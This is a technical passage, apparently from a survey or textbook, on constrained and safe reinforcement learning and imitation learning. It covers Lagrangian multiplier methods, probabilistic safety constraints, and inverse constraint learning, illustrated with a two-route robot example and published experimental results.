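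While λ is too low, the loop trains an unsafe policy, which the learner then runs to collect its next batch. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason Lagrangian methods often violate their constraints during training, even when the final policy is safe.

### Why the multiplier should move slowly

The slope of the dual function depends on the cost of the best policy for the current λ, but the learner measures the cost of its current policy, which may be far from the best one. If λ changes little while the policy improves, the policy stays close to the best one for the current λ, and step 5 approximates gradient descent on the dual function. If λ changes too fast, step 5 updates it using the cost of a policy trained for an earlier value of λ.

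Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed such a method using several time scales and the envelope theorem from economics. The theorem explains why step 5 needs only the measured cost. Raising λ changes the Lagrangian directly, and also indirectly by changing which policy is best. The learner can ignore the indirect effect because, at the best policy, a small change of policy has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian.

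Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the usual conditions on the step sizes η_λ(k) for the multiplier and η_θ(k) for the policy at update k. Each step size must have an infinite sum, so that the learner can move as far as it needs to, and its squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The ratio η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) must also tend to zero. For example, 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy these conditions. The critic must learn even faster than the policy, because the policy relies on its predictions.

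Dual descent takes the separation further by nearly solving for the best policy before each change of λ. Paternain and colleagues show that it needs at most (λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηε) multiplier updates to bring the dual function within ε of its minimum, apart from errors that depend on the step size η, the richness of the policy class and the quality of each policy search. Here λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ* is the best one. In the robot example, if λ starts at zero with η = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 450 updates. The robot needs about 30, because it goes fast every time until λ reaches 30, and each update adds 10 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1 to λ.

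Practical algorithms follow the theory only loosely. Paternain and colleagues require the policy's step size to be much larger than the multiplier's, but their experiment uses constant step sizes of 0.1 for the policy and 0.05 for the multiplier. The ratio of the step sizes doesn't by itself determine how much faster the policy changes than the multiplier, because the speed of each update also depends on the size of its gradient. For example, measuring reward in cents instead of dollars makes the policy's gradient a hundred times larger, and the multiplier must also become a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

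### RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian

Tessler and colleagues' RCPO was an early version of the loop for neural networks. It trains a single critic on the penalised reward r − λc. Their main example limits the average torque in a robot's motors. A long-run average does not satisfy the recursive equation that ordinary critics learn from, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. RCPO therefore trains the policy on the discounted total torque, but updates λ using the actual average over complete runs.

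Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost meets it. This assumption is strong, and it fails if a robot can reach a gait whose torque is above the limit but rises with any small change to the gait. The theorem also does not guarantee that the policy is the best safe one.

"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, RCPO, on six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%. Three finished slightly above the limit, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. The robot at 26.7%, HalfCheetah, earned a return of 1,547. With fixed penalty weights, it either used far too much torque (40.8% at a weight of 0.00001) or earned almost nothing (a return of −0.4 at a weight of 0.1). On Walker2d, however, the adaptive penalty removed most of the return even though the limit was barely relevant. Training with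 no penalty gave a return of 3,364 and a torque of 24.6%, while RCPO finished with a return of 592 and a torque of 25.2%.

PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that takes several gradient steps on each batch of runs. *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) credits the combination to Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019). After the first gradient step, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, so PPO weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also limits the gain from moving this ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

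PPO-Lagrangian has separate critics for reward and cost. Neither critic's target depends on λ, so the learner can change λ and immediately combine the two advantages using the new value. RCPO's single critic becomes outdated whenever λ changes. Jayant and Bhatnagar apply PPO's clipped objective, which is designed for maximization, separately to reward and cost. Because cost should be minimized, this leaves cost-reducing changes without a limit. Applying the clipped objective to the combined advantage A_R − λA_C avoids the problem.

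Current software adds the multiplier to existing algorithms. The OmniSafe library's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* lists versions of PPO, TRPO and four other algorithms, all with the update from step 5. One of its example configurations collects 10 million steps in batches of 20,000. The multiplier changes once per batch, or 500 times in total, while the policy can take many gradient steps on each batch. This separates the time scales even if the step sizes are similar. The documentation also warns that results are sensitive to the starting value of λ and its step size. Values that are too large lead to low reward, and values that are too small can lead to violations. The engineer no longer has to choose a fixed penalty, but still has to tune how the penalty adapts. PID updates, covered in a later section, change the adaptation rule.

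### Staying safe for a whole run

Some tasks require that the probability of a run ever leaving a safe region be at most δ. The substitute from the previous section, which limits the expected number of steps outside the region to δ, guarantees this but may be impossible to satisfy even when the original requirement is achievable. A policy is certain to satisfy the substitute if its probability of leaving the region is at most δ divided by the number of steps in a run, because no run can spend more than all its steps outside. For runs of 100 steps and δ = 0.05, that threshold is one run in 2,000.

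In discounted problems, the safety guarantee holds only up to a chosen time T. A step outside the safe set at time t adds γᵗ to the discounted count of violations, so late violations add very little. To guarantee safety up to T, the learner must limit the discounted count to γᵀδ, which is about 0.0003 for γ = 0.95, T = 100 and δ = 0.05. The same limit applies to violations in the first few steps, where it is much stricter than the original requirement.

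Paternain and colleagues tested the substitute on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding each of five obstacles with probability 0.999. They gave each obstacle its own multiplier. After 40,000 updates, the smallest multiplier was 1.128, for an obstacle the agent could easily go around, and the largest was 2.835, for one close to the goal. Removing the obstacle close to the goal and retraining improved the reward most, as its shadow price would suggest. When every multiplier was fixed at 1.128, the agent was not safe enough. When they were all fixed at 2.835, it was safe but received less reward than with the primal-dual method.

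The substitute isn't necessary for computing a gradient. The likelihood-ratio formula works for any number computed from a trajectory, including an indicator G that is 1 if the whole run stayed safe and 0 otherwise. The expectation of G is the probability of staying safe, so

∇ Pr(safe) = E[ G Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) proved this by working through a run one step at a time, and presented it as the first explicit gradient for such constraints. Each action's term is multiplied by the outcome of the entire run, because good later actions cannot undo an early violation.

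With this formula, the learner learns nothing from unsafe runs, because G is zero for them. This is a serious drawback early in training, when most runs may be unsafe. For the robot at x = 0.5, the true gradient of the probability of staying safe is −0.05, but the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of 0.47. Replacing G with G − 1, which again only subtracts a constant, reduces the standard deviation to 0.15. The robot then learns only from runs that hit the hazard, which helps when such runs are rare.

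The same three researchers developed a better estimate in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023). While a run remains safe, their method replaces its final outcome with a critic's estimate of the probability that it will stay safe. So a run that fails at step 80 can still provide information about its first 79 steps. They prove that this reduces the variance of the sum of the factors that multiply the log-probability gradients. The proof leaves out the gradients themselves, so they describe the reduction for the full estimate as an intuition.

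They also bound how much return the substitute can lose. Let V_sum be the best return under the substitute and V_prob the best under the original requirement. For a run with time steps 0 to T,

V_sum ≤ V_prob ≤ V_sum + λ̂ δ T/(T + 1),

where λ̂ is the best multiplier for the substitute, with cost measured as the average share of steps outside. The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the substitute is safe. For the right one, a policy that leaves the region in at most a share δ of runs spends at most a share δ of its steps outside. The substitute allows only δ/(T + 1), and loosening that limit to δ raises the best return by at most the shadow price times the difference. The bound assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. For the two-route robot the two requirements are identical, since a run meets the hazard at most once.

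The 2023 paper's primal-dual method also has guarantees, but only for averages over the policies it produces. In the long run, their average probability of staying safe is at least 1 − δ, and their average return is at least the constrained optimum minus a small error. A sequence that alternates between very safe and very unsafe policies can meet these bounds, so the guarantees do not apply to the final policy. The theorem also assumes that the learner nearly maximises the Lagrangian before each change of λ, but the algorithm in the experiments takes only one gradient step.

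Chen and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the run with 95% probability. They averaged the results over ten training runs per method.

| Method (Chen and colleagues, lunar lander) | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on a sum over steps | 89.0% |
| Direct gradient, whole-run outcome | 93.3% |
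| Direct gradient with a critic | 95.3% |

Only the last method reached the target. The result for the sum over steps is still consistent with the theory. A policy that met the strict substitute constraint would be safe in at least 95% of runs, so either the experiment used a looser limit or the learner had not yet met the strict one.

### Training on a learned simulator

Every version of the loop so far needs new runs in the real environment, including unsafe ones. Jayant and Bhatnagar reduce the number of real runs by learning the transitions. They train an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. The learner then generates simulated runs, choosing one network at random at each step, and trains PPO-Lagrangian on them. It continues as long as the policy keeps improving according to enough of the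 networks. Then it collects new real data, retrains the ensemble and starts again.

On two navigation tasks in Safety Gym, a standard set of safety tests, this method reached the same reward as ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with 450,000 real steps instead of about 2 million. Jayant and Bhatnagar report about 60% fewer hazard violations during training. They changed the state description to make the transitions easier to learn, so the reduction in real steps may be smaller with the usual description.

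A learned simulator makes the cost estimate less reliable, however. Small prediction errors accumulate over a run, so Jayant and Bhatnagar simulate only the first part of it. A shorter run has less time to incur cost, so it needs a lower limit. In their PointGoal task they simulated a tenth of the run, but scaling the limit to a tenth still let the policy exceed its limit in the real environment, which they attribute to errors in the model. They therefore multiply the limit by an adjustable factor β, which they choose by experiment. A smaller β lowers the real cost, but if it is too small the policy earns little reward.

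Suppose the two-route robot has met the hazard on 2 of its first 20 fast trips, so its simulator uses a hazard probability of 0.1. Going fast every time then has a simulated cost of 0.1, which is just within the limit, so λ does not rise. But the true cost is 0.2. Ten thousand simulated runs would reduce the standard error to 0.003, but the estimate would still be centred on 0.1. In this case, setting β = 0.5 corrects the error exactly, because the simulated limit falls to 0.05, the robot goes fast in half its runs and the true cost is 0.1. With an accurate simulator, the same β would restrict the robot to going fast in a quarter of its runs and reduce its return from 7 to 5.5.

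The ensemble offers only partial protection. Its networks start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree about situations that are rare in the data, but networks trained on the same 20 trips can all converge to 0.1. The constraint also makes the learner visit fewer kinds of states, so the ensemble gets less varied data. Jayant and Bhatnagar found this problem most pronounced in tasks with high-dimensional states, such as controlling a four-legged robot.

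## Imitating an expert under a safety constraint

The learners in the previous section observe both the reward and the cost of every step. Demonstrations can replace either signal. If the reward function is missing, the learner can copy an expert while keeping its cost under a limit, and the multiplier weights the cost. If the cost function is missing, the learner can maximise reward while staying close to the expert, and the multiplier weights the distance from the expert.

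### Copying the expert under a cost limit

*Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) studies the first case. The learner has sensors that measure cost, such as the battery level of a delivery vehicle, but it is not given the limit, so it uses the average cost of the expert's recorded runs. This estimate can be badly wrong when there are few recordings. If the two-route robot has ten recordings of the expert who goes fast in 45% of runs, there is a 39% chance that none of them includes the hazard. The limit would then be zero, and the robot could never go fast. The estimate varies less in tasks where each run has many costs.

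The missing reward comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state-action pair and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner's reward is −log D(s, a), which is high for pairs that look like the expert's. Suppose the robot takes the fast route in 60% of its runs and the expert takes it in 45%. The best discriminator outputs 0.6/(0.6 + 0.45) = 0.57 for the fast route and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.55) = 0.42 for the slow one. The rewards are then 0.56 and 0.86, so the robot shifts towards the slow route. When the robot also takes the fast route in 45% of its runs, both rewards are 0.69 and there is no incentive to shift further.

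The first of three algorithms in the paper, CCIL, makes a three-way update after each batch of runs:

1. Train the discriminator to tell the learner's pairs from the expert's.
2. Improve the policy with a TRPO step on A_R − λA_C plus an entropy bonus, where A_R comes from the discriminator's reward and A_C from the measured costs.
3. Change λ in proportion to the learner's average cost minus the expert's.

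The last step is the usual multiplier update with the expert's average cost in place of d.

MALM adds a meta-gradient, which tunes a setting of the learning algorithm by gradient steps on held-out data. It uses 70% of each batch for the three updates above and the other 30% to adjust λ again, reducing the average of (A_R − λc)². For a fixed policy and costs of 0 or 1, this average is smallest when λ equals the mean reward advantage of the costly steps, so the penalty cancels what the policy gains from them on average. This second adjustment does not use the expert's cost, so only the first one enforces the limit.

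The third algorithm, CVAG, has no multiplier. It updates the policy to increase the imitation reward when the learner's average cost is at most the expert's, and to reduce cost otherwise. Ma and colleagues' robust algorithm, described earlier, switches between the two objectives in the same way.

Shao and colleagues tested the three on 12 simulated tasks with ten expert runs each. They also tested LGAIL, an earlier Lagrangian version of GAIL that takes a known cost limit, which they set at 90% of the lowest cost of any expert run. The differences were widest on HalfCheetah, a running robot with a cost for large actions, where the expert's average cost was 547.5.

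| Method | Tasks within the expert's cost (of 12) | HalfCheetah: share of expert's return | HalfCheetah: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, no constraint | 0 | 95% | 392.1 |
| LGAIL | 4 | 52% | 1.1 |
| CCIL | 5 | 44% | 0 |
| MALM | 6 | 81% | 0 |
| CVAG | 7 | 53% | 0 |

A perfect copy would have the same cost as the expert, so the constraint matters only because copies are imperfect. GAIL's errors consistently raised its cost above the expert's. LGAIL had a stricter limit than the other methods and still exceeded the expert's cost on eight tasks, so giving a learner the limit did not ensure that it stayed within it. When the new algorithms exceeded the expert's cost, it was usually by a small amount, but even MALM, which Shao and colleagues judged the best balance of reward and cost, was over by 13.3 on a task where the expert's cost was 196.6. A learner can also keep its cost low by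 doing little. IQ-Learn, an imitation method without a constraint, stayed within the expert's cost on nine tasks but never achieved more than 36% of the expert's return.

### Maximising reward close to the expert

In the second case the learner knows the reward, and the demonstrations are its only information about safety. SCOPIL, the algorithm of Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, does not try to recover the hidden costs, which is the subject of the next section. It solves

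maximise J_R(π) + H(π) subject to Dist(π_E, π) ≤ δ,

where π_E is the expert's policy and H(π) is the entropy, or randomness, of the learner's. The reasoning is that a policy that visits the same state-action pairs as the expert, about as often, must have about the same cost, whatever the cost function is.

SCOPIL measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from expert to learner. In a state s this is

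KL(π_E ‖ π) = Σₐ π_E(a | s) log( π_E(a | s) / π(a | s) ),

averaged over the states in the recordings. The opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_E), would require the expert's probability for every action the learner might take, and the learner has only samples. In the chosen direction, the part that depends on the learner is the average of −log π(a | s) over recorded pairs, which the learner can compute. This direction also discourages the learner from dropping any behaviour the expert showed. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left in some runs and on the right in others, a learner that gives either side almost no probability pays a large penalty.

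The same direction of the divergence only lightly penalizes actions the expert never takes. If the expert always brakes in some state, and the learner brakes with probability 0.95 and accelerates with probability 0.05, the divergence from expert to learner is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. The divergence from learner to expert is infinite. This opposite direction would often be more useful for safety.

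In this reference's signs, and with the entropy divided between the two parts, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) + (1 − β)H(π) − λ( KL(π_E ‖ π) − βH(π) − δ ).

SCOPIL sets β to 0.5 and builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that already adjusts a weight α on entropy to keep the policy's randomness near a target. After rescaling, the multiplier update is

λ ← λ + η( average of −log π(a | s) over the recordings − αH(π) − δ ).

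The learner takes one gradient step on the policy and one on λ, and does not solve for the best policy first.

This update omits the expert's own entropy. Papadopoulos and Vouros justify this by treating the expert as deterministic, which is reasonable when there are few demonstrations in a very large state space and hardly any state occurs twice. The assumption is wrong for the two-route expert, whose choice is close to a coin toss, so even a perfect copy has an average −log π of 0.69. With α = 0.2, the copy's measured distance is 0.55, and with δ = 0.05 no policy can satisfy the constraint. The multiplier would keep rising, and the robot would copy the expert and ignore the reward. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) studies conflicts of this kind, which a later section discusses.

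### SCOPIL in the marble maze

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SCOPIL with inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which infers a cost function from demonstrations. They used a simulated marble maze, where the learner tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole within 200 steps. In the simple version, the ball must stay above a line and outside a circle. Forty demonstrations provided 850 state-action pairs. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested it on 40 games from the demonstrations' starting positions. ICRL trained for eight million steps, compared with one million for SCOPIL.

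| Method | Return | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | −11.31 | 1.99 |
| ICRL | −11.88 | 1.54 |
| SCOPIL | −13.46 | 0.087 |
| SCOPIL with λ fixed at 1.05 | −13.22 | 0.148 |
| SCOPIL without entropy in the constraint | −13.76 | 0.035 |

SCOPIL reduced violations by more than 90% but also reduced reward somewhat. The experiment gives little evidence that adapting the multiplier λ helped, because the versions with adaptive and fixed λ differ by 0.06 violations, while the reported spread of each result is more than 0.12. Papadopoulos and Vouros do not report the value of δ, so a reader cannot tell how close to the expert the learner had to stay.

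Dropping the entropy term from the constraint gave the fewest violations. From starting positions outside the demonstrations, this version still broke no constraints, but it rolled the ball towards the upper right of the board and missed the hole. Full SCOPIL still followed sensible paths from new positions but committed more violations than before.

In a harder maze with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game, with no other method for comparison. A third set of demonstrations included routes on both sides of the circle, and SCOPIL learned both with 0.025 violations per game. Papadopoulos and Vouros also argue that staying close to the expert makes the return at least as good as the expert's, but SCOPIL's return was higher than the demonstrations' only in the two-sided case (−16.16 against −18.30). It was slightly lower in the hard maze (−21.84 against −20.85)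 and much lower in the simple one (−13.46 against −4.50).

### What closeness guarantees

For the two-route robot, let the distance between two policies be the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of routes, known as the total variation distance. A robot within δ of the expert goes fast in at most a share 0.45 + δ of runs, so its expected cost is at most

0.2 × (0.45 + δ) = 0.09 + 0.2δ.

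The limit is 0.1, so δ = 0.05 is safe, and it happens to allow the best policy.

That calculation uses the hazard probability of 0.2, which the robot does not know. If it knows only that a run costs between 0 and 1, it must assume that every run in which it departs from the expert could cost 1. The bound becomes 0.09 + δ, so δ can be at most 0.01, and the robot can earn at most 6.76 instead of 7. With just two routes this is too pessimistic, because an expert with a cost of 0.09 who goes fast 45% of the time cannot be facing a hazard above 0.2. But if there were a third route that the expert never took, the recordings would not limit how dangerous it could be, and the pessimistic bound would be the right one. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), so using it to guarantee a distance of 0.01 requires a KL limit of 0.0002. The robot must also know the expert's average cost,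 but the standard error from 100 recorded runs is 0.03, three times the 0.01 safety margin.

In longer tasks one departure can change everything that follows. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, prove a bound for rewards whose proof works equally well for costs:

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_E) + (2ε / (1 − γ)) √D_max.

D_max is the largest KL divergence from expert to learner in any state, and ε is the most that a single action can change the learner's expected future cost. The proof follows the expert's runs and compares the expert's action at each step with the learner's in the same state. The difference in expected future cost at each step is at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies in that state. Summing these differences over time with discounting multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ).

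With γ = 0.99 and costs of up to 1 per step, ε can be as large as 100, and the factor in front of the square root is 20,000. Guaranteeing at most one extra unit of cost would require D_max to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which no finite set of recordings could verify. Papadopoulos and Vouros rely on a similar bound that Achiam and colleagues proved in 2017. These bounds explain why imitation tends to preserve safety, but they are far too loose for choosing δ.

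### Errors that compound

The proof requires the two policies to be close only in states the expert visits. The learner's behavior in other states affects the bound through ε, and the demonstrations contain no information about that behavior.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy only to predict the expert's recorded actions. Its best-known weakness is compounding error, in which a mistake takes the policy into states the expert never visited and it does not know how to return. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the policy makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each step. If it recovers at once, it is off course for one step per run on average. If it cannot recover, the average is 37 steps, because an early mistake spoils the rest of the run. In either case it agrees with the expert 99% of the time in the expert's own states, so comparing its actions with the recordings does not show whether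 it can recover.

Practical methods average the divergence across states, and Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that a small average can hide large gaps in rarely visited ones. They consider this usually acceptable because the learner is unlikely to reach those states, but that is true only as long as the learner behaves like the expert. Rare states also matter more for safety than for reward, since a careful expert seldom enters dangerous situations and so leaves few recordings of how to get out of them.

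The methods of Shao and colleagues are less exposed to this problem. Their learner runs its policy in the environment, the discriminator evaluates the pairs it visits, and the sensors measure cost even in unfamiliar states. SCOPIL also runs its policy, but it checks its constraint only in the expert's states. In other states, the learner receives a reward but no safety signal, which is consistent with the increase in violations from new starting positions.

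### Learning only from recordings

Sometimes the learner is not allowed to run its policy until training is over, so it can't discover its own mistakes and must learn what is dangerous from the data. The data can include recordings of unsafe behaviour, such as drivers running red lights. OSIL uses a small set of these non-preferred trajectories, which have high return and high cost, and a large set of trajectories with high return and varying cost. Neither set has reward or cost labels.

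OSIL first trains a cost model c̃(s, a) with outputs between 0 and 1. If C_N is the predicted total cost of a non-preferred trajectory and C_U that of one from the large set, training raises

exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U)),

the modelled probability that the first is the worse of the two. Some pairs have the wrong label, because the large set contains unsafe runs too, but the ranking is right on average. A second loss gives similar internal representations to steps from the same short stretch of a run. An earlier method by the same researchers, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, also learned a cost from non-preferred trajectories.

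A critic Q_c then learns to predict future cost under c̃, and the policy minimises

−log π(a | s) + α Q_c(s₀, π(s₀)),

averaged over the large set. The first term is behavioural cloning, which stands in for the unknown reward, since the recorded runs all have high return. The second penalises predicted cost from the starting states.

Burnwal and colleagues derive this loss from a constrained problem with a limit b, but the loss does not contain b. The weight α grows when the policy's first action has a higher predicted cost than the recorded one. It has its base value if the predictions are equal, and is 2.7 times as large if the policy's is higher by 1 throughout. A true multiplier would instead depend on how the policy's cost compares with the limit. The cost model could not support a real limit anyway, because it is trained on rankings, and a predicted total of 10 need not correspond to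 ten actual violations. An engineer therefore cannot use this method to require that the hazard occur in at most one run in ten.

Burnwal and colleagues compared OSIL with plain cloning and three methods that reweight the recordings, on three speed-limited robots and three navigation tasks. They report that OSIL outperformed the best of these on cost by nearly 2.8 times on average while keeping its return. The ratio is hard to interpret because zero on their cost scale is the cost of a reference learner with true labels, not zero cost. On one navigation task, results worsened as they cut the non-preferred set from 50 trajectories to 5, though OSIL stayed ahead. When they filled that set with unsafe runs that also had low return, no method learned a safe policy, because a task can be done badly in many ways and a few examples do not show the learner which feature to avoid.

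### Two kinds of expert

A second expert is another source of information. It is often easier to record one operator driving fast and another driving carefully than to find one who does both well. Staying close to the careful expert makes no use of what the fast one knows. If the careful expert always takes the slow route, a robot that stays within a distance of 0.05 of that expert earns at most 4.3.

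*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the learner to state-action pairs that the careful expert visits, and matches the fast expert's visit frequencies as closely as that restriction allows. It finds the occupancy measure μ, scaled to sum to one, that minimises KL(μ ‖ μ_fast) and gives no weight to any pair the careful expert never visits. In the terms used here, every such pair has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 0.

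The occupancy measure must also satisfy the flow equations, which contain the unknown transition probabilities. DexDICE gives each equation its own multiplier and replaces the probabilities with recorded transitions from a larger unlabelled dataset. The solution is a weight for every recorded state-action pair, and the multiplier λ on the safety constraint raises the weights of permitted pairs by a factor of e^λ relative to the rest. Behavioural cloning with these weights then produces the policy.

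No finite λ excludes a pair completely. If the fast expert goes fast in 90% of runs and the careful one never does, the learner's probability of going slow is 94% at λ = 5 and 99.96% at λ = 10. This is the failure of Slater's condition described earlier, since no policy can go below a limit of zero. The policy network also leaves unsafe actions possible, because it outputs a bell curve that gives every action some probability. Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy confined to the estimated safe region never enters the unsafe one if the estimate is accurate enough. They state that the cloned policy lacks this guarantee.

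The design also assumes that everything the careful expert does is safe, however often it is done. The usual two-route expert, who goes fast in 45% of runs, breaks this assumption. Both routes appear in the recordings, so the constraint allows the robot to go fast every time, at twice the permitted cost. DexDICE suits hazards that the learner must never touch, but it cannot represent a risk budget, which depends on how often the learner takes each risk.

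DexDICE estimates the safe region from few recordings by training a classifier to distinguish the careful expert's pairs from the unlabelled ones. It sets the classifier's threshold to reject about 1% of the careful expert's pairs. Seo and colleagues tested the method on 38 simulated tasks with ten recordings from each expert. DemoDICE-S replaces the constraint with a penalty on distance from the careful expert. TraC, a safe learning method that normally needs reward and cost labels, received estimated labels here.

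| Method | Tasks within the cost limit (of 38) | Tasks with the best return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast expert | 5 | 1 |
| TraC | 29 | 9 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |

Staying close to the careful expert was thus about as safe as using DexDICE, and the benefit of the new constraint was a higher return. In a smaller set of experiments, DexDICE did poorly when it had only two recordings of the careful expert, and also when almost none of the fast expert's runs were safe.

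Seo and colleagues also trained a real wheeled robot on 114 joystick runs, of which ten were deliberately fast and ten deliberately careful. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, and took 16.9 seconds on average. A clone of the careful runs took 36.0 seconds, failed twice, and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. Compounding error would explain why a clone of careful driving was unsafe. However, ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

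## Inferring an unknown constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning tries to recover a constraint that an engineer could apply to a new task. Neither SCOPIL, which keeps a learner close to an expert, nor OSIL, which ranks behaviour by how unsafe it looks, produces one. The learner knows the reward function and has recordings of an expert who maximises that reward within an unknown constraint. It looks for a cost function c and a limit d under which the expert's policy is the best one allowed. It can then pursue a different reward under the same constraint, using any of the methods described above.

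The learner needs to know the reward because demonstrations alone don't show whether an expert is pursuing a reward or obeying a constraint. For example, an expert who always takes the slow route may be avoiding a hazard on the faster one, or may prefer the scenery. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives this ambiguity as the reason most methods assume a known reward.

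Demonstrations cannot determine the scale of the cost, because multiplying the cost function and the limit by the same positive number leaves the permitted policies unchanged. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) therefore fixes the limit in advance and learns only the cost function. It learns soft constraints, which limit expected total cost as in a CMDP, whereas most earlier work learned hard constraints, which forbid certain states or actions.

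### The maximum-likelihood form

In 2020, Scobee and Sastry turned the search for hard constraints into a maximum-likelihood problem. They modeled the expert as someone who usually, but not always, picks the trajectory with the highest reward. In an environment without chance events, the probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) = φ(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ φ(τ′) exp(R(τ′)),

where φ(τ) is 1 if the constraint allows the trajectory and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all trajectories. The learner looks for constraints that make the recordings probable. Forbidding a recorded trajectory makes their probability zero. Forbidding any other trajectory removes a term from Z and so raises the probability of the recorded ones.

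If we ignore the chance element in the hazard, a model that allows both routes gives the slow route a probability of e⁴/(e¹⁰ + e⁴), or 0.25%. Forbidding the fast route raises this to 100%, so if an expert always goes slow, even a few trips are strong evidence of a constraint. If the fast route earned 1 instead of 10, the model would give the slow route a probability of 95% even without a constraint, so slow trips would be weak evidence of one. The method is therefore better at finding dangers on high-reward routes than on routes the expert would rarely take anyway.

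Forbidding everything the expert didn't do would raise the likelihood most of all, so these methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the recordings. Searching every combination is intractable, and Scobee and Sastry add constraints greedily. In 2021, Malik and colleagues replaced the search with a neural network φ(s, a) that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. The value for a whole trajectory is the product over its steps. Differentiating the average log-likelihood of the recordings gives

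E_expert[ Σ ∇ log φ(s, a) ] − E_model[ Σ ∇ log φ(s, a) ],

where the second average is over trajectories that the current model predicts. Each update raises φ on pairs the expert visits and lowers it on pairs the model visits more often than the expert does.

In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticise the product as too strict because one unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory look unsafe. Small doubts also accumulate, so a 100-step trajectory with φ = 0.99 at every step gets a value of only 0.37.

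Like the constraint in DexDICE, a hard constraint can't represent a risk budget. The usual two-route expert takes the fast route in 45 runs, which would be impossible if that route were forbidden, so the learner has to allow it. The model then predicts that the expert takes the fast route 99.8% of the time.

### One round of the game

A different formulation handles soft constraints and treats inference as a game between a policy and a cost function. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, write it, following earlier work by Kim and colleagues, as

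minimise J_R(π_E) − J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E) for every cost function c in a chosen class.

The learner must earn as much as it can without doing more than the expert of anything that some cost function could count. Checking every cost function at once is impractical, so algorithms look for the one that best separates the learner from the expert, retrain the policy under it, and repeat. In the version of Gaurav and colleagues, the learner keeps a collection of all the policies it has found and alternates two steps:

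1. In the policy step, it finds the policy with the highest return whose cost under the current cost function is at most d, and adds it to the collection.
2. In the cost step, it chooses a new cost function that makes the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible while keeping the expert's cost at or below d.

The robot fixes d at 0.09 and starts with a cost function that is zero everywhere. The policy is therefore unconstrained, and the policy step gives x = 1, with a return of 10. The cost step then assigns a non-negative cost f to each fast trip and s to each slow one. The collection contains only the policy that always goes fast, which has cost f, while the expert has cost 0.45f + 0.55s. Maximising f while keeping the expert's cost at 0.09 gives s = 0 and f = 0.2.

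The next policy step is an ordinary constrained problem with the Lagrangian

4 + 6x − λ(0.2x − 0.09).

Its dual function has its minimum at λ = 30, and the best permitted policy is x = 0.45. This policy matches the expert's, so no cost function can separate the two and the alternation stops.

The robot observed no costs, and its estimate of 0.2 matches the hazard probability only because of the choice of d. Fixing d at 0.45 instead would give f = 1 and a multiplier of 6, with the same permitted policies. The method also assumes that the expert uses the whole budget, so the robot will be as cautious as the expert even if the true budget allows more risk.

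Neither step needs the transition probabilities, but the learner has to run each policy to measure its return and cost. These policies may be unsafe until the cost function is right. In the first round, the robot goes fast every time, at twice the true limit.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert's, provided that no other policy earns the same return. Their practical algorithm loses this guarantee because, to avoid finding the lowest-cost policy in a growing collection, it raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of those policies. That average can rise because the costs of policies already over the limit increase, while a newer unsafe policy stays within the limit.

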